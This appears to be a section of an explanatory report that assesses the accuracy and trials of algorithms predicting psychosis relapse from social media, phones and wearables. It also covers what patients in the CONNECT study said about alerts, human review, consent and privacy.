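The Northwell group has also tried to detect relapse from Google searches. *Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity* (Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) compared 42 four-week periods before a relapse admission with 51 periods just after a discharge, using data from 38 patients. Two of the models reached an AUC of 0.71. One detected 26% of the relapse periods and wrongly flagged 8% of the post-discharge periods, while the other detected 53% and wrongly flagged 25%.

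If about 6% of periods ended in an admission, as in the Facebook sample, roughly 18% of the first model's flags and 13% of the second's would be correct. Both figures are higher than the 7% for Facebook posts, but the first model would miss three out of four relapses. The comparison is rough because all the healthy periods came from the weeks after a hospital stay, when people's lives and searches may be unusual in other ways.

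*Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness* (Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues, 2020) used Facebook messages and images from 223 people to build a model for distinguishing people with schizophrenia, people with mood disorders and healthy volunteers. It did not test relapse prediction. A systematic review, *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, found only two relapse studies based on internet activity, one using search histories and one using Facebook posts.

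In *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, De Choudhury (2025) reports that the collaboration has recruited more than 350 patients since 2018, about half of whom have been admitted for a relapse. Large trials of the tools in clinical care remain a goal. De Choudhury doubts that a relapse classifier, even one with 85% accuracy, would necessarily help a clinician make decisions about a particular patient.

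The same chapter describes the 2019 model more favourably than the original results justify. It repeats the predictive value of 66% and adds that the model detected 79% of relapses 30 days in advance. The 79% does not appear in the 2019 paper, and the model needed posts from the whole month before each admission, so it could not have detected relapses 30 days ahead. Even if a model caught 79% of relapse months and correctly cleared 71% of healthy ones, only about 16% of its flags would be correct at the sample's ratio of relapse to healthy months.

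A working service would also need a steady supply of posts. THRIVE at first let participants log in and transfer their data automatically. Social media companies then restricted this kind of access, largely because of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. After that, participants had to request an archive, wait for a link that could take days to arrive, download the files and upload them to the hospital. One man with schizophrenia told Yoo and colleagues that his cognitive symptoms made him forget the link until it had expired, so he had to start again.

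People could repeat this process every few months, which is often enough for research but far too infrequent to warn of a relapse in the coming weeks. A phone can collect data every day without a social media company's permission, and most research on relapse warnings now uses phones and wearables.

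## Relapse warnings from phones and wearables: accuracy and trials

A phone-based relapse predictor compares a patient's current behavior with that patient's usual behavior. Most systems use passive sensing, which can cover calls, texts, screen use, location and movement, and a smartwatch can add heart rate. Some also use active symptom monitoring. Software reduces the data to daily measurements, estimates the patient's normal range over weeks or months, and flags a day or week that falls too far outside it. The system can then alert the patient, staff or both.

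### From sensor readings to an alert

*Uncertainty-Driven Anomaly Detection for Psychotic Relapse Using Smartwatches* (Tsalkitzis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newest designs. A smartwatch measures movement, steps and heartbeat, and the software averages the readings over five-minute periods. A neural network uses two hours of these averages to forecast the heart readings for the next five minutes. The researchers train it on about 200 days when the patient was well, so it learns how that person's heart normally behaves during a walk or a night's sleep.

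Five small networks, each trained on a slightly different sample, then make the same forecast. They should roughly agree on a familiar kind of day and disagree more on an unfamiliar one. The software averages their disagreement over the day and compares it with the patient's healthy days:

anomaly score = (today's disagreement − average on healthy days) ÷ (highest on healthy days − lowest on healthy days)

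A typical healthy day scores about 0, and the system flags any day that scores above a cut-off. After trying several cut-offs, the team chose −0.1 for this model and −0.2 for a second model that also used sleep times. Both are below zero, so the system would flag an average healthy day. Cut-offs that low suggest that relapse days did not reliably score higher than healthy ones.

Like the Facebook model, this one learns only from healthy periods, so it can detect that a day is unusual but not why.

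### The first phone studies

In a pilot study, *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia through digital phenotyping* (Barnett, Torous and colleagues, 2018), 17 patients at a Boston clinic used the Beiwe app on their own phones for up to three months. Anomalies in their movements and social behaviour were 71% more frequent in the two weeks before a relapse than at other times.

This was early evidence that behaviour changes before a relapse, but it is far from a usable warning. Later papers report data from 15 patients, five of whom relapsed. If all 15 took part for 90 days and none relapsed more than once, only about one in 12 anomalies would have fallen in the two weeks before a relapse.

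A larger study in the United States and India had a similar problem. Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023), in *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, found anomalies 2.12 times as often in the month before a relapse as in periods without one. But according to *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, only 13 of the study's 188 anomalies (7%) were linked to a relapse.

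The most heavily studied data come from CrossCheck, a project at a New York hospital that monitored outpatients with schizophrenia for up to a year. *Predicting Psychotic Relapse in Schizophrenia With Mobile Sensor Data* (Zhou, Lamichhane and colleagues, 2022) used data from 63 of these patients, 20 of whom had a total of 27 relapses. Besides hospital admission, the definition of relapse included a medication increase, a marked rise in symptoms, suicidal thoughts and violence, among other things.

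The team described each day with 504 numbers (21 measurements for each of 24 hours) and sorted the days into nine typical patterns, such as an active day with many calls or a day of long sleep and little conversation. The model predicted whether a person would relapse in the following week from four weeks of data, including how closely each day matched a pattern and how often the person switched between patterns. The team counted a warning as correct if the person relapsed within four weeks.

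The best version had an F2 score of 0.23. This measure combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV), giving more weight to sensitivity:

F2 = (5 × PPV × sensitivity) ÷ (4 × PPV + sensitivity)

A perfect model would have an F2 score of 1. Zhou and colleagues' model scored 0.23, with a sensitivity of 66.2% and a PPV of only 6.3%. They compare this score with 0.042 for random guessing, which is a weak baseline. About 3.7% of the CrossCheck data came from the weeks before a relapse, so a system that flagged every patient every week would have a sensitivity of 100%, a PPV of 3.7% and an F2 score of 0.16.

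Zhou and colleagues do not report how many false alarms each patient would get, but their figures allow an estimate. The sensitivities of the different versions of the model all fit a total of 80 pre-relapse weeks, which gives roughly these results:

| | Relapse within four weeks | No relapse within four weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 53 | 788 | 841 |
| No flag | 27 | 1,294 | 1,321 |
| Total | 80 | 2,082 | 2,162 |

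Each patient would get about 1.6 false alarms a month. A flagged week was about three times as likely to precede a relapse as an unflagged one (6.3% versus 2%), but a nurse who phoned after every flag would call about 39% of patients each week.

The team tested the model on each patient after training it on the others, a fairer test than the Facebook model had. But the training and test data were not fully separate, because the researchers had used everyone's data to define the nine patterns.

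A more accurate model can still give mostly false alarms when relapse is rare. Henson, D'Mello and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia*, reported a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75%. At CrossCheck's relapse rate, about 12% of that model's flags would be correct.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Using AI to Detect Psychosis Relapse* (Ghelfi, Healy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research up to January 2026 and found ten studies. Four used CrossCheck data and three used data from e-Prevention, a Greek smartwatch project, so the evidence comes from far fewer groups of patients than there are papers. In the CrossCheck studies, sensitivity ranged from 25% to 77%, and the highest positive predictive value (PPV) listed in the review's table was 10%.

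The table below shows three recent smartwatch studies and one that used questionnaires.

| Study | Patients and relapses | Result | Tested on a separate group of patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, Speed and Taylor (2025) | 10 patients, 560 relapse days | AUC 0.63 | No |
| Tsakmaki and colleagues (2025) | 7 patients | Sensitivity 99%, PPV 98% | Yes, 30 patients: sensitivity 85%, PPV 76% |
| Tsalkitzis and colleagues | 8 patients, each with at least one relapse | AUC 0.50 to 0.52 | No |
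| Hammoud, Georgiades and colleagues (2026) | 256 patients, 47 of whom relapsed within a year | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 58%, PPV 38% | No |

In *Relapse prediction using wearable data through convolutional autoencoders and clustering*, Yan and colleagues trained a separate model for each e-Prevention patient and found that data from sleep were more useful than data from waking hours. In one patient, the average heart rate during sleep was about 79 beats a minute on healthy days and 88 on relapse days, while the difference during waking hours was not statistically significant. A plausible reason is that walking, coffee and arguments also affect heart rate while a person is awake.

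The AUC of 0.63 is modest and probably overstates the model's accuracy. It was the best score among eight versions compared on the same test data; the others scored between 0.50 and 0.59. More than half of the test days were relapse days, far more than a clinic would see. The model also had to recognise days when the patient was already in relapse, which is easier and less useful than warning of relapse beforehand. Only two of the ten patients had schizophrenia, and the definition of relapse included episodes without psychotic symptoms.

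Tsalkitzis and colleagues report an 8% improvement over the method that won a competition on e-Prevention data. That figure comes from averaging the AUC with a second measure that depends on how common relapse days are in the test data. On AUC alone, their combined system scored between 0.50 and 0.51, no better than guessing, compared with 0.44 for the winning method.

Tsakmaki and colleagues report much better results with a model that uses variations in the time between heartbeats. According to Ghelfi and colleagues, it is the only model in the review that was tested on an outside group. Its sensitivity fell from 99% to 85% in that group, which would still be excellent. But the 99% figure comes from seven people, and the PPV of 76% is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the outside data came from relapses. If half of it did, the model's PPV would be far lower in everyday use,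 where relapses are rarer.

In *Using smartphone-based assessment of social experience to predict relapse in first-episode psychosis*, Hammoud and colleagues used questionnaires instead of sensors. They recruited patients from ten early intervention services in England and Wales. An app asked patients once a day, for up to 30 days, who they were with and how they felt about it. Those who felt better about their social situation, whether alone or in company, were less likely to relapse. Simply being alone was a less consistent predictor of relapse.

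With five completed questionnaires, the model flagged everyone in the test who went on to relapse, along with 42% of those who did not. With three, it caught only 54% of relapses, but 70% of its flags were correct. The two versions had similar AUCs (0.83 and 0.81), so most of the difference probably comes from the risk threshold each version used. The paper's confidence interval of 100% to 100% for the perfect sensitivity is an artefact of estimating it by repeatedly resampling the test results, because resampling a group with no missed relapses can never produce one.

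This is the largest of the four studies and the most relevant to ordinary clinics, but its model estimates only who will relapse within the next year, not when. A service could use it to decide who needs more frequent appointments, but not to decide whom to phone in a given week.

### Why the warnings are often wrong

Developers have few relapses to learn from. In CrossCheck, a year of monitoring produced more than 18,000 days of data but only 27 relapses. Most patients' days fitted a typical pattern more closely as a relapse approached, but some patients showed the opposite trend. With so few examples, a model can easily learn the habits of a handful of people instead of warning signs that apply to other patients.

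Missing data are a more awkward problem because they can look like a routine. Zhou and colleagues expected people who kept to a routine to be less likely to relapse, but before a relapse, patients often moved into a "routine" in which almost every sensor read zero. The researchers suspect that these patients had switched off their phones a few days before the relapse. Of the 24 relapses with enough data, 11 were accompanied by unusual patterns, mostly a shift to inactive sensors. The researchers found no clear change in any single measurement before the others.

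A phone that stops sending data may therefore be one of the better warning signs, but this is also common, and days with almost no sensor readings made up 14% of the CrossCheck data. The gap looks the same whether the battery died or the patient switched the phone off out of fear, and someone who no longer wants to be monitored may have good reasons unrelated to illness. Zhou and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros, so the model could still detect them, whereas an earlier CrossCheck study used average values, which could hide them.

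Questionnaire data also have gaps. Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge that people in the early stages of a relapse may have been less likely to answer the questionnaires, which could make the model look more accurate than it would be across all patients.

Even complete data cannot show why a person's behaviour has changed. A new job alters their sleep and travel, a holiday takes them somewhere unfamiliar, and flu keeps them at home. Patients could report such events in an app, or a clinician could phone to ask about them, but both would take some of the effort that passive sensing is supposed to save.

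### EMPOWER: daily questions and a call from staff

Finding out whether warnings help patients requires a trial that compares people who receive them with people who don't, because accuracy figures cannot show this. The main trials so far have used questionnaires with fixed rules for raising an alert, rather than sensors and machine learning.

In *The EMPOWER blended digital intervention for relapse prevention in schizophrenia*, Gumley, Bradstreet and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned eight community mental health services in Glasgow and Melbourne to use the EMPOWER app or continue usual care. The 73 participants, 42 of them in the app group, had all relapsed within the previous two years.

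The app asked 22 questions a day about wellbeing and possible early signs of relapse. It replied with self-help messages, and users could see their answers on a chart. After four weeks, it had a baseline for each user. If later answers differed from the baseline by more than a set amount, the app prompted the patient to check in, and two members of the research team got an email. A nurse or psychologist on the team looked at the answers and decided how to respond, ideally within a day. According to the trial's protocol, *Early Signs Monitoring to Prevent Relapse in Psychosis*, the response could range from self-help to action by the whole care team. Peer support workers also contacted each participant about every two weeks, usually by phone.

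Of the 41 people who had the app set up, 33 completed the four-week baseline, and they went on using it for an average of 31.5 weeks. But participants rarely shared their data with their keyworker, and even less often with relatives. Gumley and colleagues had expected the app to help patients and clinicians make decisions together, but the results did not support this. Many care coordinators also left their jobs during the study.

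The trial was designed to test whether a larger one was feasible, and it was too small to establish whether EMPOWER prevents relapse or hospital admission. The researchers put the comparison of clinical outcomes in an appendix and drew no conclusion about effectiveness. Even a clear difference in outcomes would not have shown whether the algorithm, the clinicians' calls or the peer support workers caused it.

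The findings on harm are more informative. The researchers recorded 13 app-related adverse events in 11 people. The one serious event was a hospital admission partly related to the person feeling overwhelmed when the app was installed. Ten people left the app group during the year, compared with one in usual care. Of the ten, seven withdrew, two moved away and one died of causes unrelated to the study. Gumley and colleagues link the higher dropout to the burden and adverse effects of self-monitoring.

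They had also worried that daily questions about warning signs would make people more afraid of relapse, but after 12 months, fear of relapse was 7.5 points lower on a questionnaire in the app group. The published confidence interval runs from −14.45 to 0.60, which would include no difference. The upper end is probably a misprint for −0.60, which would put the estimate in the middle of the interval. The comparison also leaves out most of the people who quit, so it may miss those who quit because the questions frightened them. The result is reasonable evidence that monitoring did not increase fear among people who continued, but it does not show that monitoring is harmless for everyone.

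False alarms can also do harm through the way staff respond. *Using EMPOWER in daily life*, an interview study, warns that staff may overreact to normal ups and downs. Patients who fear this reaction may stop reporting early signs, and a system that depends on their answers would lack the information it needs.

### The German trial and other early-warning programs

A German trial is testing a simpler system that alerts the patient's own clinician. *The ILIA study* (2025) describes the plan for 110 outpatients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder at eight sites. One group receives usual treatment alone. The other also uses an app for a year, answering ten questions a week about warning signs and getting feedback on the screen. If the answers cross a threshold, both patient and clinician receive an alert. They can then get in touch and decide together whether to change the treatment,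 but the clinician does not have to change anything.

The published plan contains no results on relapse, admissions or harm. This trial may also be too small to show whether the app reduces relapse. The researchers say about a third of patients relapse within a year. If the two groups are the same size and the app halves that rate, the trial would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference in relapse rates. It could still detect changes in other outcomes, such as symptoms or days in hospital.

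Leaving the response to clinicians is realistic, but earlier projects suggest that it is a weak point. *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Smartphone Active Symptom Monitoring in Psychosis* (Lewis, Fraccaro and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which patients rated 14 symptoms two to four times a day and their answers went to electronic care records in two NHS trusts. Gumley and colleagues say that earlier studies of this kind managed to monitor patients but had difficulty changing what clinicians did. The report of a 2015 trial of a Czech telemedicine system described psychiatrists' adherence as "a new factor" in preventing relapse.

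Some evidence suggests that acting on early signs can help. Gumley and colleagues cite a 2013 Cochrane review in which fewer people relapsed or returned to hospital when their care included training to recognise and manage warning signs. However, the trials were of poor quality, and the review found no difference in time to relapse. The programs also trained patients and staff to spot the signs themselves, so the review does not show that an automatic alert would work as well.

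Sensor-based warnings have even less support, because neither EMPOWER nor the German trial tests them. *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis* (2026) calls for randomised trials to test whether acting on anomalies in phone data helps patients. CONNECT's predictor will combine questionnaires with passive sensing, and its researchers have asked people with psychosis what they would want it to collect and whom it should notify.

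## What 58 people with psychosis said about relapse prediction in the CONNECT study

CONNECT is a British project to predict psychosis relapses from phone questionnaires and passive sensing. Six universities run it with NHS services in England, Scotland and Wales, and the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, is the main funder. The study will cost £12.5 million, according to the University of Manchester's *Digital psychosis monitoring system trial launches* (2022).

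The CONNECT team interviewed 58 NHS patients about its relapse prediction system between November 2022 and November 2023, while still designing it. *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* covers what they said about the algorithm. A companion paper, *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* (Eisner, Ball and colleagues, 2025), covers what they said about sensor data.

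### What participants were judging

None of the participants had used the system, because it did not exist yet. In interviews that typically lasted about 45 minutes, a researcher explained how a computer learns from examples, using YouTube and Netflix to illustrate. The researcher showed pictures of the data a phone or watch can collect and explained that the algorithm would alert clinicians when a relapse seemed close. Most participants seemed to follow the explanation, but a minority did not, even after more examples. The researchers also note that people were less familiar with AI then than they are now.

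The team had no algorithm to test, so it could not give participants error rates. Participants who said they could accept some mistakes had to imagine how many there would be. Most warnings in the sensor studies so far have been wrong, and someone who imagined an occasional mistake might feel differently about a false alarm every few weeks.

The participants came from Manchester, Glasgow, Edinburgh, London, Sussex and Wales. Their average age was 39, about a third belonged to an ethnic minority, 24 lived alone and five were in hospital.

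People with experience of psychosis also worked on the study. The McPin Foundation coordinates a panel of 12 people who have had psychosis or have a relative or friend who has. Two people with psychosis commented on the interview guide to make its explanations clearer. Four others took a short training course, coded three of the transcripts and challenged the researchers' draft themes. Patients in the project behind the Facebook model had much less influence. But CONNECT was already funded when the interviews began, so patients could more easily affect how the predictor would work than whether anyone built it.

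Three of the researchers, including project leader Sandra Bucci, co-founded CareLoop Health, a university start-up that develops digital products for schizophrenia. They therefore have a financial interest in patients accepting this kind of monitoring, although both papers report strong objections to it in detail.

### Where the project stands

The algorithm is still unfinished. The project's registry entry, ISRCTN's *CONNECT* (2023), was last updated in July 2026 and lists the study as still recruiting. Enrolment started in March 2024, and the team aims to recruit 1,100 people who have had an acute episode of psychosis in the past two years. Each participant wears a Fitbit or smartwatch and answers questions in an app for 12 months. The team dropped the Samsung Galaxy Watch because it recorded too little usable data in a pilot (Bladon, Ainsworth and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Wearable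 Devices for Remote Monitoring in Psychosis*).

The researchers will build the algorithm on data from 800 participants and test it on the 300 who join last. If a fifth to a third of those 300 relapse within the year, roughly as in earlier research, the test will include 60 to 100 people who relapse, compared with 27 relapses in the whole CrossCheck dataset. CONNECT's test should be much more informative, although it will not show how well the algorithm works outside the services that helped build it.

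The team will identify relapses from patient records. An episode counts as a relapse only if the person had at least moderate psychotic symptoms or disorganisation for a week or more. Their functioning must also have declined or their risk increased, and services must have stepped up their response. This definition covers more than hospital admissions, but it leaves out people who become very ill without any service noticing.

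Participants' care does not change during the study. On its recruitment page, *CONNECT*, Greater Manchester Mental Health NHS Foundation Trust tells volunteers that taking part will not treat their psychosis. A later study would have to test whether the predictions help clinicians act earlier. Recruitment is due to end in June 2027 and the project in July 2028, seven months later than the ISRCTN registry listed in December 2025.

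### Mistakes at the start and mistakes that continue

Most participants expected a new algorithm to make mistakes, as other new software does. But they wanted the people running it to explain its known limits before anyone signed up. If it made an error, they wanted to hear about it quickly, get an apology and have someone check on them.

They also expected the system to get better. One participant compared repeated false alarms to the boy who cried wolf, and another had lost interest in a watch's stress readings because they were so often wrong. A few people would accept only a system that never made mistakes, or doubted that any app could be accurate enough.

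Participants who expected false alarms to be a temporary problem could be disappointed. More data may improve the model, but because relapses are rare, most alerts will probably still be wrong. Users need to know this before they start, or they may think the tool is broken when it is working normally.

Some participants thought a false alarm could bring on the relapse it predicted, because a person who is told they are relapsing might worry, think about it constantly and then become unwell. Nobody has shown that this happens. In the EMPOWER trial, fear of relapse did not rise among people who kept using the app. Other CONNECT participants would welcome even a mistaken alert, because it would remind them to look after themselves.

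People also worried that the app would miss a relapse. Someone who trusted it might take the lack of an alert as proof that they were well and, by the time they noticed a problem, no longer want help. One woman's voices did not like her talking about her mental health, and she thought a missed relapse would reinforce what they told her. Several people considered missed relapses worse than false alarms, because they could clear up a false alarm by talking to someone.

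Others were not worried about missed cases as long as the app was added to normal care. One said that a relapse the app missed would also have gone unnoticed without it. This is true only if patients and staff stay as watchful as before. The online CBT supporters thought they might do less for patients predicted to do well, and a nurse with a large caseload could easily do less for patients without alerts.

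Wrong alerts might also stay in a person's medical record. One participant would agree to monitoring only if inaccurate information was not kept. The researchers add that a clinician who reads an alert years later may treat it as fact and believe it over the patient. They recommend a clear procedure for correcting errors, with a named person or team responsible for it.

Services will often be unable to tell which alerts were errors. If a nurse phones after an alert and changes the treatment, and no relapse follows, the alert may have been wrong or the help may have worked. Services could label every alert in the record as a prediction and put the patient's own account beside it.

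### A phone call before any decision

Nearly everyone who discussed human review wanted an alert to lead to a conversation before anything else happened. They said sensor data could mislead for everyday reasons, such as exercise raising the heart rate. One participant slept until about 1 p.m. two or three times a week because they enjoyed it, which a clinician who knew them would recognise as normal. Participants trusted questionnaires more than sensors because they supplied the answers themselves. One suggested that the phone could ask people who stayed in whether they were enjoying being at home.

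Participants disagreed about who should check the alerts. Many assumed it would be their own clinician, but one doubted that mental health teams would know how to interpret the data. Several suggested a dedicated team that would confirm or reject alerts and use the results to improve the algorithm. One wanted independent oversight if a private company owned the system, because the public does not elect company bosses.

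The patient's nurse knows the patient but probably doesn't know the model. A dedicated team that knows the model could check for technical faults, such as a watch that had stopped recording, but because it wouldn't know the patient, the nurse would call the patient. Someone would still have to be accountable for the final decision, and the interviews did not settle who.

Participants also wanted a way to contest an alert, and suggested that the patient, relatives and clinicians should all be able to report that it did not match what was happening. One person would try the system only if their view was taken into account. Others saw feedback mainly as a way to train the algorithm. The researchers recommend building a way to give feedback into the system.

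A patient's objection should count immediately when staff decide what to do. But it would be safer to train the algorithm on what happened over the following weeks, as far as anyone can establish that, than on the objection itself. People often lose insight during a relapse, and each sincere "I'm fine" from someone who is becoming ill would train the algorithm to ignore real warning signs.

### Fear of being detained and fear of being ignored

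Many of the worries about false alarms were about how staff would respond. The British participants feared being "sectioned" (detained in hospital under mental health law) or having their medication increased, and several were speaking from experience. American patients had similar fears about the Facebook model.

One participant, who had been detained and given long-acting injections against their will, described a possible alert as "ammunition" for clinicians. Their relationship with the team had recently improved, and they briefly thought monitoring might be useful, but then again feared that staff would one day confront them with something a machine had detected. Another participant, who had been treated by two teams, thought monitoring would have helped with the supportive team but that the other would have used it to put them in hospital.

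A third participant's mother had misunderstood a stressful day and phoned the care team. Soon three staff were waiting to section the participant, and the mother had to write to the hospital explaining her mistake before it would release the participant. No algorithm was involved, but an automatic alert could start the same chain of events, and staff might find it harder to question a computer than a worried parent.

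The researchers conclude that trust in the algorithm depends heavily on trust in the clinical team. People who had a good relationship with their clinicians were generally less concerned about errors, because they expected staff to check with them and believe what they said. This makes sense because the same false alarm could lead to a friendly call from one team and a forced admission from another.

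The researchers also suggest that a highly accurate system would require less of this trust, but in some cases it may require more. A few participants objected to correct alerts because they might want to hide that they were getting worse. "Sometimes it's best not to give all the information to psychiatrists," said the participant who had been detained. More accurate monitoring would be more threatening to someone in that position.

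Other participants expected staff to do nothing. They described overworked clinicians and services that were hard to reach by phone. One thought an alert could leave a person worrying for days before anyone responded. Another said being flagged and then getting no extra support would feel like rejection.

Staff have some of the same concerns. The main worries of the 59 professionals interviewed for *Mental Health Professionals’ Perspectives on Digital Remote Monitoring* included workload, responsibility, accuracy, privacy and the effect on relationships with patients. But the CONNECT researchers note that clinicians in earlier studies rarely mentioned their power over patients, except when asked whether monitoring should be compulsory. Some clinicians also admitted they might distrust the data, because patients could exaggerate symptoms to get support or play them down to avoid treatment.

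Overstretched services could react in both of the ways patients fear. Staff who have time only for emergencies may ignore an early warning, then admit the person to hospital once they are very ill. Participants suggested making the work manageable by setting aside staff time for alerts, sharing alerts among colleagues or checking them only in working hours. The researchers recommend telling patients, before they agree to monitoring, what staff will do after an alert, and a service that cannot respond as promised is not ready to use the system.

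### Who decides, and who gets the alert

Almost all participants believed that monitoring should be voluntary and rejected making it a condition of care. One participant called such a condition blackmail. Participants also pointed out that some people do not own a smartphone and that others would be paranoid about the technology.

Formal consent might not be enough to protect this choice. One participant had seen staff label people who refused antipsychotic medication as unwilling to engage, and feared the same would happen to people who refused monitoring. Patients who expect refusal to count against them may agree to monitoring they do not want.

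Participants were divided about who should receive an alert:

| Recipient | Hoped-for benefit | Worry |
|---|---|---|
| The person | A "wake-up call" for someone who has not noticed that they are getting worse | It could cause panic or feel intrusive, and one man thought it might make him switch his phone off |
| Clinical staff | They can add context, choose how to raise the subject and offer help early | They may overreact or ignore it, and the person loses control over what staff know |
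| A relative or friend | They can visit, start a conversation and help the person get support | It could frighten them or strain the relationship, and some families are unsupportive |

More participants were willing to share alerts with their clinical team than were against it, but several wanted to be told first or at the same time. One wanted the team to be told first and to contact people the participant trusted, and then wanted to hear the news from a person, not the app. Another preferred to show the data to clinicians at an appointment, but recognised that this could be too late for someone whose condition was getting much worse.

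Some participants worried that alerts would distress their relatives. One man said his wife got upset even when they talked about things he had done in the past, so messages about his low mood or suicidal thoughts could be too much for her. A woman whose family lived far away expected a false alert to make them panic, since they could not come and see that it was wrong. But another participant, who did not always tell their carer everything, thought an alert would give the carer a chance to help.

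Because preferences differ so much, no single default will suit everyone. The researchers recommend asking each person at the start who should get alerts, then reviewing the answer regularly. They also advise services to explain the system and its accuracy to any relative who will receive alerts.

### What participants hoped it would do

Participants saw advantages in the system, mainly getting help earlier, and some were enthusiastic about it. They imagined using a warning to rest, do things that had helped before or contact someone, and so avoid the disruption of a full relapse. A few days' notice could be worth a good deal of inconvenience to someone who lost a job or spent months in hospital because of their last relapse.

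People with nobody around to notice a change might gain most. One woman said an alert would be "a bit of a relief" because people who live alone do not notice things. A participant whose early signs had been spotted by family and friends thought a watch would be more useful to someone isolated. Others liked the idea that somebody was looking out for them and felt less alone, though some people saw the same feature as surveillance.

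Participants also hoped alerts would help staff decide whom to contact first. The person whose mother had phoned the care team liked the idea of a nurse getting a message to call a particular patient that day. Others thought the data could help someone get an urgent appointment or a hospital bed. Setting priorities like this is a sensible use of a model that can rank patients by risk, even if most of its flags are wrong.

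But triage could make monitoring less voluntary. If an alert moves a patient up the queue, someone who refuses monitoring may wait longer for the same help, even though monitoring isn't formally a condition of care. A service would need to keep other quick routes to an appointment and check whether unmonitored patients were waiting longer.

Some participants expected an algorithm to be fairer than people. One described doctors repeating false information about them and dismissing their corrections. This participant liked a system that took information directly from the patient, so nobody else could distort it. Questionnaires could help because they give clinicians a dated record in the patient's own terms.

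The prediction itself is less independent of staff, because CONNECT's definition of relapse relies on patient records and on whether services stepped up their response. If staff respond sooner to some groups than to others, or describe the groups' behaviour differently, the algorithm will learn from those differences. The team will need to compare the algorithm's errors across groups before anyone can call it less biased than a clinician.

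Participants also expected software to save staff time by analysing far more data than a person could. It would save time on analysis, but staff would then have to phone the people it flagged, so whether it saves time overall depends on how many alerts it sends and how many crises the calls prevent.

### Location, judgement and control over sensor data

Participants had stronger and more specific privacy concerns about sensors than about questionnaires. Of the 58 participants, 43 acknowledged a possible privacy problem, though many were not very troubled by it. Some 25 had minimal concerns about passive sensing, while seven reacted strongly against it. One of the seven said it would be like wearing a wire. Eisner and colleagues found no clear pattern by age, other personal characteristics or region, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

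People who were comfortable with sensing often said that phones already collect this data or that they had nothing to hide. Location was the most sensitive type of data, and 20 people were uneasy about it. Some disliked being tracked on principle, and others thought it could make them paranoid. Participants also noticed that location and phone records could reveal drug use, an affair, a violent relationship or who they slept with. A clinician might learn these things without having asked and be unable to help.

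Participants also feared that staff would judge ordinary habits. One worked from home and sometimes preferred to stay in afterwards, but would feel obliged to go out if a keyworker could see the data. Another imagined people walking more and seeing more friends just to impress their psychiatrist. Changing their behaviour for staff would reduce patients' freedom, and could also cause an algorithm that relies on changes in normal behaviour to miss a relapse.

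Passive sensing had advantages over questionnaires. It would keep working when a person was too ill to answer questions. Many participants were interested in how their sleep affected their mental health. Several had gone missing while unwell. One had lost about seven hours during a dissociative episode, in which a person feels cut off from themselves or their surroundings, and had used an app to work out where they had been.

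For this reason, about half of those who discussed the precision of location data wanted the exact position, while the other half preferred an approximate one. The current CONNECT study collects deliberately blurred locations, which protect privacy but would be little help in finding someone in danger. An emergency service would also need staff to watch the data at night and at weekends, and patients might wrongly assume that someone was.

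Participants suggested several ways to keep control of their data. Users could choose which data to share, let the algorithm use data that clinicians could not see, or press a button to pause collection. One person proposed separating health data, such as sleep and heart rate, from personal data, such as calls and location. Eisner and colleagues report that *Service Users’ Views on Digital Remote Monitoring for Psychosis*, a survey, also found that people were more willing to share health data than personal data. In CONNECT, the most common preference was to renew consent once a month.

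In CrossCheck, some patients seemed to switch off their phones shortly before a relapse, so a gap in the data can be a warning sign. If the system treats use of the pause button as a warning sign too, pausing is no longer a free choice, but if it ignores pauses, it may miss people who stop sharing because they are becoming ill. One participant suggested that users say each day whether they plan to wear the watch, which would at least distinguish a deliberate pause from a flat battery. Users could also decide in advance, while well, whether staff should call them after a long pause.

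### Recommendations that are harder to follow

The two papers contain several dozen recommendations. Many are straightforward, such as explaining the system in plain language, telling users how accurate it is and collecting only the data it needs. Others involve conflicts between things participants wanted.

In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, the researchers suggest that developers may wish to favour sensitivity over specificity, since some participants considered missed cases worse. The invented service from the start of this report gives an idea of the cost. It monitored 1,000 people, of whom 50 relapsed in a month:

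| Sensitivity | Specificity | Relapses caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 90% | 70% | 45 | 285 | 14% |

The more sensitive setting catches five more relapses but raises 95 more false alarms, or 19 false alarms for each extra relapse caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert, so a service should decide how it will respond before it chooses the cut-off. It could also use two cut-offs, with the lower one only prompting the person to answer a few questions and the higher one leading to a call.

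The call may not settle whether the person is relapsing. One participant said that if they disagreed with an alert, they would have to persuade the doctor or accept that the computer was right. The researchers say clinicians will need skill to weigh the alert against the person's account. Skill may not be enough, though, when someone who is relapsing believes they are well.

Suppose a nurse phones all 230 people flagged at the first setting in the table, and that half of the 40 who are relapsing say they are fine, as do 95% of the 190 who are not. The nurse then hears "I'm fine" from about 200 people, of whom 20 are relapsing. Accepting every answer would leave half of the relapses the tool caught without follow-up, but overriding every answer would mean disbelieving about 180 people who are right.

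These proportions are invented, but the problem will arise with any predictor whose alerts are mostly wrong. An alert followed by a denial is a weak reason to force treatment, but a much better reason to take a step that does little harm if the person is well, such as calling again in three days or, with the person's earlier permission, asking a friend how they seem.

The researchers suggest that patients could write down in advance what they want to happen after an alert. This plan could name a friend to call and steps to try before hospital, and it would suit people who know that they lose insight. Clinicians could still legally detain someone, so a patient who has been sectioned before may not trust the plan. That patient can delete the app or refuse to wear the watch, but it is much harder to opt out of a prediction based on medical records the service already holds.

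## Risk scores computed from health records without asking the patient

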